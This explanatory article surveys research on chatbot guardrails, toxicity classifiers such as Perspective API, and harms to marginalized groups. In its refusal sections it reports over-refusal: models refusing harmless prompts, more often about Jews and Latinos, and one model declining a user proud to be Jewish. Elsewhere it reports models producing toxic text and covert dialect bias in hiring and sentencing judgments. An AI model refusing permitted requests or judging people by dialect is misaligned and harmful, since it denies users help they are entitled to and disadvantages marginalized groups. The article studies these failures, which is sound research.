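# AI ethics scholars on chatbot guardrails, toxicity and harms to marginalized groups

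## What are chatbot guardrails, and what harms are they meant to prevent?

A chatbot answers typed messages using a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Much of that text comes from the web, so the model can also learn to write racist, sexist and otherwise hateful things. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are any measures that keep a chatbot from producing unwanted output. They range from deleting web pages before the model learns from them to having the chatbot reply, "I can't help with that."

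Developers also build guardrails to stop chatbots from helping with crimes or encouraging self-harm. Guardrails against hatred and stereotypes have their own literature, much of it by AI ethics researchers. The term loosely covers scholars of language technology, fairness in machine learning and human-computer interaction, who work at universities and at the companies that build the systems. They disagree about much, including what counts as a harm. Their opponents, the anti-censorship critics, are free-speech advocates, politicians and developers who object that guardrails suppress lawful speech or favour one political outlook.

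### One hateful request, from start to finish

A user might ask a chatbot to write a leaflet warning the neighbours that Muslim families spread disease. A guardrail can act at five points, the earliest long before the user types anything.

Language models begin with pretraining, a long first phase of learning from raw text. A pretraining filter removes some of that text beforehand, using a list of forbidden words or a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a classifier over the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it marked 4.3% of the documents as toxic. OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums, yet at least 4,000 of the training documents had circulated on WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit banned.

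A filter gives the model fewer such leaflets to learn from. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering at Google's Jigsaw unit, warned in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that filtering may also leave the model with little to draw on when someone asks an ordinary question about Islam, because harassment of a group and discussion of it often appear together. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering with a classifier. But *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey and test of pretraining filters, found that developers' interest had shifted towards measures taken after pretraining, and that most developers do not disclose how their filters work.

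After pretraining, the developer can train the model further. Gehman and colleagues tried a simple version on GPT-2 by training it again on non-toxic documents only. Chatbot developers now also train on sample replies and on people's ratings of replies, so that the model learns to refuse the request for the leaflet. Somebody has to decide which replies are good, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this training favours the raters' norms of professionalism, risk and proper behaviour. OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists rules from it, including one against hateful content directed at protected groups, which the leaflet plainly breaks.

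A developer can also leave the model as it is and interfere with how it picks words. At every step a language model gives each word in its vocabulary a raw score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next word. Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of interfering. A word filter sets the probability of every slur and swearword on a list to zero. Vocabulary shifting is gentler. In simplified form it computes

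new score = old score + 3 × (the word's association with non-toxic text)

so that toxic words stay possible but come up less often. A more elaborate method uses a classifier to nudge the model's internal state while it writes, at a cost of 14 seconds per passage where plain GPT-2 needed 0.2. Researchers call all of this detoxification, along with the further training. The trouble with word lists is easy to see from the leaflet, which needs no slur at all. "Muslim", "families" and "disease" are ordinary words, and a filter that banned the first of them would also block a question about mosque opening hours.

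The fourth point is the guard model, a separate model that labels a chatbot's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. It can block the request before it reaches the chatbot, or the finished leaflet before it reaches the user. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two guard models that anyone can download, take their definition of "unsafe" from a written policy that the operator supplies. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they point out that whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as hatred, and that operators track changes to a policy no better than companies tracked changes to older classifiers.

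When a guardrail blocks a request, the user sees a refusal, meaning that the chatbot declines all or part of the request. The refusal may come from the model's training or from the guard model's label, and the user often can't tell which. OpenAI has said that one part of its Model Spec covers every reason it wants its models to refuse a request. In the same announcement, it embraced "intellectual freedom", however controversial the topic. These two commitments are in tension whenever a request is offensive but lawful.

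Developers layer several guardrails so that if one fails, another may hold. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. It works best if the layers fail on different requests, and layers that all depend on one classifier would tend to fail on the same ones.

### What harm the leaflet does

If every layer fails and the chatbot writes the leaflet, the result is what researchers call a representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is depicted or left out, even if nobody has lost a job or a flat. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outputs that cause this harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Writing that gay men are unmasculine stereotypes them, calling bisexual people messed up demeans them, and denying that bisexuality exists erases them.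 The leaflet falls under demeaning, which in this taxonomy includes tying a group to disease.

Scholars disagree about what makes a chatbot's output harmful. Corvi and colleagues argue that an output does harm by entrenching a social hierarchy, and that it does so as soon as the system generates it, regardless of how any reader later feels. Chien and Danks, whose 2024 taxonomy they discuss, focus on effects on people's minds, such as stress or a changed sense of their own identity. The difference determines what data researchers need. They can measure how often a model demeans a group from a sample of its replies, but they have to study people over time to learn whether anyone withdrew from public debate as a result.

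A chatbot can cause representational harm without a hateful request. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 short texts from five 2023 language models, using prompts such as a story about an American doctor caring for a patient. The prompts didn't mention race, gender or sexuality, but the models implied them through names and pronouns. By the researchers' count, people from minorities would see subordinate portrayals of their group hundreds to thousands of times as often as representative or empowering ones. The study inferred race from first names and relied on earlier psychology research for the harm to readers, without testing any readers itself. Developers have also since replaced all five models. Still, a filter for rudeness would miss stories in which the patient always has the minority name, because they contain nothing rude.

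Another kind of harm is the denial of jobs, housing, credit or services, which researchers call allocational harm. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on pairs of self-introductions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. All 19 labeled the writer hireable less often when the introduction was in African American English, by 30 percentage points on average. An employer using such a model to screen applicants could turn people away for their dialect.

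Tests that vary names give a different result. All 19 models Törnberg tested rated people with Black-associated names slightly more hireable than people with White-associated ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models judge 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues consider a reversed gap no fairer. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected only the bias auditors look for, which fits the results but remains a guess.

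No real applicant lost a job in these experiments. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), itself an audit of hiring systems, cautions that researchers often report a model's associations without establishing any consequence for decisions. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models attached more negative housing-related adjectives to African American English and to a Nigerian vernacular, but it did not establish an effect on housing decisions. A court case may come closer to showing real consequences. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California let class-action claims go ahead against Workday, a maker of screening software, over alleged discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Guardrails against hateful output would be of little use in any such case, because a screening model can harm applicants simply by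 rejecting them.

Researchers expect both kinds of harm to fall hardest on marginalized groups, which have less power or standing because of traits such as race, religion or sexuality. Part of the reason is the training text, which contains far more harassment of some groups than others, and skewed portrayals from which a model learns to associate some groups more than others with being qualified or creditworthy. The ratings that developers collect afterwards can add the raters' own ideas of what sounds professional. The same output also does more damage to a group that already faces prejudice. A leaflet linking such a group to disease adds to many others like it, while a silly generalization about accountants usually has little effect.

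### Turning rudeness into a number

Nobody can read millions of chatbot replies, so researchers score them by machine. The standard tool for most of the past decade was Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help newspapers and forums moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic text as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave the conversation.

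Jigsaw trained the classifier to predict the labels that human raters gave to comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sites. It gives any text a score between 0 and 1, which researchers usually read as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains a score of 0.6 as six in ten raters calling the comment toxic. Gehman and colleagues counted any text scoring 0.5 or above as toxic. When they checked the scores by hand, their judgements agreed with the classifier on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2.

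Hartmann and colleagues reject reading the scores as probabilities. Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, and hardly any real collection of text has that proportion. If a score of 0.9 is a true probability within that set, the odds of toxicity there are 9 to 1. In a collection where 2% of texts are toxic but which is otherwise alike, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 2/98, giving about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of roughly 16%. About five in six texts with that score would therefore not be toxic.

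The definition also has problems. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude *and* likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues read its instructions to raters as requiring only one of the two. Toxic posts also don't reliably drive people away. In one experiment Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing such posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments, and research by the team behind Perspective API showed that raters' identities affect how they label comments about identity.

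The service also scores a sentence without information about who wrote it or to whom, so a victim who quotes a bully word for word gets the same score as the bully. Because rudeness isn't the same as hatred, a hateful leaflet written in polite, official-sounding prose might score quite low.

### Why the closure of Perspective API matters

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for Perspective API, its comment filter. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. The closure matters beyond comment filtering because so much research relies on the tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. In 61 of them it helped grade language models, and in 29 it filtered the models' training data. Vasserman told Tech Brew that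 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and slang change. But it didn't number the versions and announced only some of the updates. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text with the newer classifier. In RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that researchers commonly use to test models, the number of openings rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. On a public ranking of 37 models, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd when its existing replies were rescored. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all old text before making comparisons, which nobody can do after December.

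Testing could also be circular, because a developer could use Perspective API to choose the training text, or to teach a model which words to avoid, and then use the same service to check whether the detoxification had worked. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks a harmless sentence by a gay man as toxic, an error that Jigsaw itself documented early on. The filter deletes similar sentences, the model learns to avoid them, and its test score improves as a result. In the process, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the field's working definition of toxicity narrowed to the cut-off point of one system, owned by a single company.

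They base their argument on a literature review and haven't measured how much the loop distorted any particular model. They also concede that Perspective API looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, while closed competitors publish less for critics to examine.

The replacements for Perspective API aren't clearly better. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, and its model can change without a change of name. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer human labels, or open classifiers with numbered versions, controlled by a body independent of the companies whose models it tests. In the meantime, they have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can still look up old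 scores in this archive but can't use it to score new text.

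## Why do ethics researchers call guardrails necessary but insufficient?

The best-known evidence that language models need guardrails comes from models that had almost none. GPT-2 and other models of its time continued whatever text a person gave them instead of chatting, and an ordinary opening could lead to vile text.

### What models wrote before chatbots

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from about 100,000 sentences on web pages shared on Reddit, cutting each sentence in half. They gave a model the first half and had it write a continuation of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), 25 times for each opening. They then scored every continuation with Perspective API, using the usual cut-off of 0.5 for toxic text.

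GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for 48% of the non-toxic openings and 88% of the toxic ones. GPT-3, a far larger model, did no better, and even a model set to write like Wikipedia wrote something toxic for 44% of the non-toxic openings.

The 48% is easy to misread, because an opening counts as soon as a single try goes wrong. If every opening carried the same risk *p* on each try, then

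1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.48, so *p* ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6% of continuations. Real openings differ, and one that leads to toxic text on most tries still counts only once, so the true average must be at least 2.6% and could be a good deal higher. At 2.6%, a service that wrote a million short passages a day would produce 26,000 toxic ones.

The openings were also a harder test than everyday text. Gehman and colleagues deliberately chose half of their sentences from those scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" openings were the first halves of toxic sentences. Even without an opening, though, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of writing something toxic within 25 tries.

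Gehman and colleagues then tried their remedies on GPT-2. The table gives the share of openings that led to toxic text at least once.

| Remedy | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | 43% | 81% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM, which steers the model with a classifier | 17% | 49% |

Banning a list of words barely helped. Further training may well have worked better than PPLM, although PPLM had the lower rate of toxic output. PPLM is so slow that the researchers gave it only 10 tries per opening, on a tenth of the openings. It produced toxic text for 17% of those openings, while the model with further training did so for 23% in 25 tries. If all openings are equally risky, that is about 1.8% per try for PPLM and 1.0% for further training. No remedy was reliable, since 327 openings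 drew extremely toxic text, scoring 0.9 or more, from every model in the study, including the detoxified ones.

GPT-2's toxicity likely came from its training data. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in that data were toxic, as were 2.1% in an open replica. When they trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, its rate of toxic output on non-toxic openings rose from 48% to 77%.

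But they had doubts about their measuring tool, Perspective API. It relied heavily on swearwords, overestimated toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention minorities, and could miss subtler prejudice. A remedy that only removed swearwords from a model's output would therefore seem more effective than it was.

Current chatbots produce toxic text much less often. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 of the same openings through two newer open models, Llama and OLMo, 100 times each. The vast majority never led to toxic text, although one unfinished sentence about Hillary Clinton did so in 19 of 100 runs on both models. Training after pretraining explains some of the improvement. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the version of Mistral 7B that follows instructions was less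 toxic than the raw version.

How far the rate of toxic replies has fallen depends on what researchers count. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hateful, that researchers use to stress-test models. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave ToxiGen prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and reported a toxic ratio of 39.5%. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) also used ToxiGen on that model and found that it went along with toxic prompts in 0.11% of cases. The first study measured how toxic the replies were, while the second had another language model judge whether each reply assisted or agreed with the hatred. A reply that repeats an insult to reject it could count as toxic in the first study but not as going along with the prompt in the second, which may explain part of the gap.

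Commercial developers report progress too. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, though that comparison isn't specific to hateful content. Gains can also be reversed, as happened when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in 2025.

### Bias without slurs

A model can stop using slurs and still rate some people lower than others. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this on 12 models, the most recent being GPT-4. They gave each model short texts in African American English and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same thought with "I am". Then they asked what the speaker was like, without ever mentioning race. For each adjective,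 the method compares two probabilities:

association = average of log [ P(adjective after African American English) / P(adjective after standard English) ]

A value above zero means that the model ties the word more closely to African American English.

The top adjectives for GPT-2 and two other early models included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, the associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans in a series of studies since 1933. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on people's ratings, gave only positive stereotypes when the researchers asked openly about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that such training hides the racism without removing it. The dialect also affected decisions. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's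 statement was in African American English.

Later models show a similar bias, but the contrast between polite overt responses and hidden prejudice is less clear. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-era model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three favoured standard English. The gap grew when a model saw both tweets at once, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to make this kind of comparison.

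In side-by-side ratings, telling DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further. Hofmann and colleagues' account implies that an explicit label should have narrowed it. Perhaps the label "African American Vernacular English" doesn't trigger the same trained caution as the word "Black". Some of the gap may also reflect judgments about writing style more than about people, because it was largest for traits such as articulation and incoherence and close to zero for determination.

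Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same score. The gap shrank for half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but when it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, a housing study of ten open models, gives reason for caution about the size of such effects. On average, a negative adjective was about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English, but trivial differences, such as a speaker liking red rather than blue, moved the probabilities nearly as much. In the roommate test, "dirty" and "clean" both became more likely, whereas a consistent prejudice would raise one and lower the other. In Törnberg's hiring test, all 19 models marked applicants down for the same dialect. This is stronger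 evidence because the test recorded the models' actual answers.

Fine-tuning can even widen a gap in how a model portrays different groups. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, gave models openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and" and let them continue. A classifier then marked whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. After pretraining alone, Llama 13B portrayed transgender and nonbinary people negatively more often than men and women, by 3.86 percentage points. After further training on sample replies and then on people's preferences between replies, the gap was 13.06 points.

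The sample replies seem to have caused much of the problem. Training on preferences alone narrowed the gap in three of the four models, though Llama 7B's fell only from 7.02 to 6.84 points. These were all research models, now several years old, and the classifier's "negative" category is broad. Many of the continuations that turned negative were about hardship or rejection, and a story in which a trans woman loses her job might be sympathetic to her. Still, a model that turns most mentions of trans people into tragedies gives a skewed picture of their lives, and a toxicity filter isn't designed to prevent that.

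Developers may not notice because few of them check. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed developers' published bias tests for 15 leading model families and found that they routinely compared men with women but seldom covered anyone else.

### Who gets the protection

Guardrails also protect some groups more than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for demeaning text from the WildGuardMix dataset and inserted the name of each of 41 groups into every request. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

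The models were more likely to refuse when the target was a marginalized group, although GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Refusals were most common for Jews, Muslims, Mexicans and transgender people, and least common for Taoists, Americans, Canadians, French people and men. Khorramrouz and Levy call this pattern a bias, since a request to demean French people is also a request for abuse. A scholar who thinks, like Corvi and colleagues, that demeaning text does harm by entrenching a social hierarchy could defend some of the pattern, but that argument doesn't explain why Taoists should get less protection than any other religious group in the test.

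Al Hasan and Biswas looked at two kinds of failure together, over-refusal of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones, in 21 open models. One might expect a model that refuses more to be safer. On a test made up largely of borderline prompts, they found almost no relation between the two failures (a correlation of −0.03):

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts complied with |
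|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Airavata, a small Indian model, did badly on both usefulness and safety, while Qwen did well on both, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

Refusal rates differed between groups within a single model. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jews and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might be discriminatory. Guardrails can therefore give a group strong protection from abuse and still make it harder for its members to talk about themselves.

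Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people much less well. They highlight Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities. This is weak evidence about models in general, since most of the 21 models complied with well under 1% of ToxiGen's hateful prompts. The two judges used in the audit also disagreed about what counts as harmful compliance. One put Llama 3.1 8B's rate at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. The judges agreed closely on refusals, so the over-refusal results are more reliable than the compliance results.

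The protection guardrails provide can also depend on who is asking. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. Users who said they were Black were refused more often. Requests phrased in African American English or Singaporean English were refused less often, but the answers were more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suspect that the guardrails react to explicit identity words. They used only one scripted phrase for each dialect, so the result may not hold for how people really write.

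The differences between languages are larger. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, built a test in ten African languages, among them Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. A language model drafted situations set in particular countries, with safe and unsafe requests for each, and native speakers checked them. The test covers several kinds of danger besides hatred. Because every prompt also exists in English, the comparison is fairly clean. These are the scores out of 100 for handling requests safely:

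| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 |

The judge was another OpenAI model, which might favour GPT-5.6 Luna, but that wouldn't explain why Llama loses more than half its score when the language changes. Some of the apparent safety was also accidental. Weaker models often gave garbled, unhelpful replies to dangerous requests, and a simple count of unhelpful replies would have included these as refusals.

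Guard models did poorly at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages. Nearly half of them scored about 53% or less, when guessing would score about 50% because half the requests were unsafe by design. Llama Guard tended to miss harmful requests, while several others flagged harmless ones. It looks like developers could fix this, because Azime and colleagues trained a small guard model on their own data and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

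### What guardrails leave alone

Some ethics researchers think better guardrails wouldn't be enough, because guardrails act on what a chatbot writes without changing the business behind it. In an influential version of this argument, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argued that even an enormous collection of web text over-represents dominant viewpoints. It urged developers to select and document their data carefully instead of scraping whatever they could find.

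OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by their popularity on Reddit, whose users were disproportionately male. Gehman and colleagues classed this choice as a representational harm in itself, because it determined whose language the model would learn. A guardrail can suppress insults after training, but it can't add the language of people the data left out.

Guardrails also depend on workers who read and label abusive text to train classifiers. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence, hatred and sexual abuse. Their labels went into a system for making ChatGPT less toxic, which protected users from this material but exposed workers who had far less power to refuse it.

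Employers can treat these workers better. Azime and colleagues paid their annotators more than the average daily wage in their countries, warned them about the content, and offered breaks and support. They also had a language model write the unsafe prompts, partly so that annotators would see less harmful material. Good conditions address the complaint about exploitation, but the company that orders the labels usually still decides what counts as hateful.

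Bender, a linguist, and the journalist Decca Muldowney go further in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026), rejecting the position that chatbots do harm but people can use them responsibly. They call it untenable because anyone who takes it ends up defending the companies that sell the systems. They concede that people who turn to chatbots often have real needs, but argue that this doesn't prove that chatbots meet those needs or are worth the harm to others. They want people to ask how else a need might be met, and to stop treating "AI" as one thing, so that a researcher can keep using a program that reads scanned pages without having to defend chatbots.

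The post is about use, not guardrails, but its argument easily extends to them. A guardrail makes a chatbot more acceptable without changing who owns it or whose work went into it.

Many of their colleagues would reply that partial protection still reduces harm, whether or not the industry is just. If each demeaning reply does damage, a guardrail that stops half of them prevents half the damage, and the people it spares gain nothing from a demand that it stop them all. Further training roughly halved the share of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text, and today's models do far better.

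A guardrail could make a biased model look safe. An employer who sees only courteous answers about African Americans might trust the model to screen applicants. The covert bias would then do more damage than open insults, which would have put the employer off. Hofmann and colleagues found results that make this plausible, but they tested models, not employers, so how often it happens is unknown.

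Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a guarded chatbot with. If the company would release the chatbot anyway, the alternative is the same chatbot without guardrails, and partial protection is plainly better. If the public or a regulator accepts the chatbot only because it has guardrails, the alternative is no chatbot, and Bender and Muldowney have a much stronger case. The first comparison seems more realistic for general chatbots already in daily use. It is less convincing for tenant screening, where landlords can still read the applications themselves.

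## Do guardrails silence the groups they are meant to protect?

A guardrail can block hateful text only if a program first detects it, and such programs often mistake harmless text about a group for an attack on it. Early toxicity classifiers flagged sentences like "I'm gay".

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace the error to the comments used to train classifiers. People who abuse gay men or Muslims usually name them, so identity mentions (words that name a social group) often appear in abusive comments. The labelers add to the error because many of them don't know African American English and misread it as rude.

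Suppose that 40% of training comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, compared with 5% of other comments. A classifier that used only this word should score any comment containing it at 0.4, eight times the score of other comments. A real classifier also uses the surrounding words, but "I'm gay" has so few that it could still get a high score. This can happen even if nobody who built the classifier is prejudiced.

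### Pages that never reach the model

Filtering by word list is a cruder version of the same mistake. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million web pages used to train Google's T5 model. C4's makers had deleted every page containing any word on a public blocklist originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases. The list includes "sex" and a spelling of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves.

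Dodge and colleagues compared the collection with and without the blocklist, using a program that estimates a page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, and if it treats swearing as a sign of African American English, the 42% partly measures swearing.

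African American English made up 0.07% of pages in the finished collection. The removal rate implies that its share was only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied, so most of the scarcity predated the blocklist. A developer who dropped the blocklist would still be training a model on very little of the dialect.

The study ranks identity mentions by how much more often they coincided with a removal than they would by chance, but it doesn't give their removal rates. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", ranked above words for races and ethnicities. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". Most of these pages therefore contained the kind of material the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex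 marriage.

### What detoxification does to a model's English

Xu and colleagues studied this next stage. They applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured the damage with perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −average of log P(each word, given the words before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. A model with high perplexity on someone's way of writing tends to continue it poorly.

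PPLM, which steers a model with a classifier, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on non-toxic tweets with identity mentions. Some of the increase probably came from training the classifier on news-site comments and then testing on tweets. The two sets of tweets also differed in more than their identity mentions, so the comparison is rough.

The test of African American English was better controlled, because each tweet had an equivalent in White-aligned English. Even before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With GeDi, a method that mixes in the predictions of a second, smaller model, the ratio rose with the strength of detoxification and approached 400 at an extreme setting. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, and the researchers ran their main comparison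 at a hundredth of that strength.

Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets also found that every detoxified model strayed from the subject more often when the opening was in African American English. One tweet was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the White-aligned version with an ordinary clause and the African American English version with gibberish about an "unlimited number of vistors".

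A user could respond by switching dialect, which Xu and colleagues regard as a harm in itself, but has no similar workaround when the chatbot avoids a topic. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that, according to a 2018 news report, would discuss Christianity but not Islam. A Muslim user would have been unable to chat with Zo about Ramadan, even though the chatbot would not have insulted them.

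Microsoft has shut down Zo, and GPT-2 is obsolete. Training on human ratings can introduce the same bias if the raters misread a dialect, but the size of the effect in GPT-2 is weak evidence of its size in a current chatbot.

### Do newer guard models make the same mistake?

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences from the web that mention a gender or a region of origin. These are the shares of sentences that some of the systems flagged:

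| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Blocklist used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |

All three guard models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues call the result epistemic erasure, because developers may remove mentions of a group before training and then suppress them again when people use the chatbot.

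The rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary sentences because the identity comparison covered only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. On the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guard model marked between about 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. The comparison set also may not be quite what the paper describes. If every sentence in it had set off a filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77%.

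The last row of the table doesn't fit the usual explanation well. Dolma's classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comments, so it should associate transgender people with abuse, but it flagged mentions of them slightly less often. The large gaps appear in the blocklist, which consists of sexual words, and in guard models that tend to agree with it. Perhaps many of the transgender mentions came from pornographic pages. The same may be true of the Central American mentions, of which the blocklist flagged 99.3% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Whether a guard model should flag sentences from such pages is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the model can recognise hatred.

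To find out how many of the flags were mistakes, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students on an internship read 500 sentences and say which they would remove. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure can't be read as the error rate in everyday use. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but the study's agreement score implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, since both nearly always answered "keep".

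The readers also considered much more than whether a sentence was hateful. One would keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" so that sex workers wouldn't feel unrepresented. That may be a good reason to leave the page in the training data, but it's hardly evidence that a guard model misclassified the advertisement.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, avoided part of this difficulty by counting only harmless text. They ran short comments, film plots and television synopses through five moderation services, including Perspective API, Llama Guard and OpenAI's service. For each group they computed

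speech suppression = share of the group's harmless texts flagged ÷ share of all harmless texts flagged

so a value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags text about the group twice as often as text in general. For plots and synopses, "harmless" meant that the film or episode had an age rating of roughly PG-13 or below.

Seven of the nine groups came out above 1, including women, LGBT people, non-white people and disabled people, but also men and white people. Only straight people and Christians did not. This fits the idea that any mention of identity can set off a classifier better than it fits the claim that guardrails single out marginalized groups. Arguments about race, for example, also involve the word "white".

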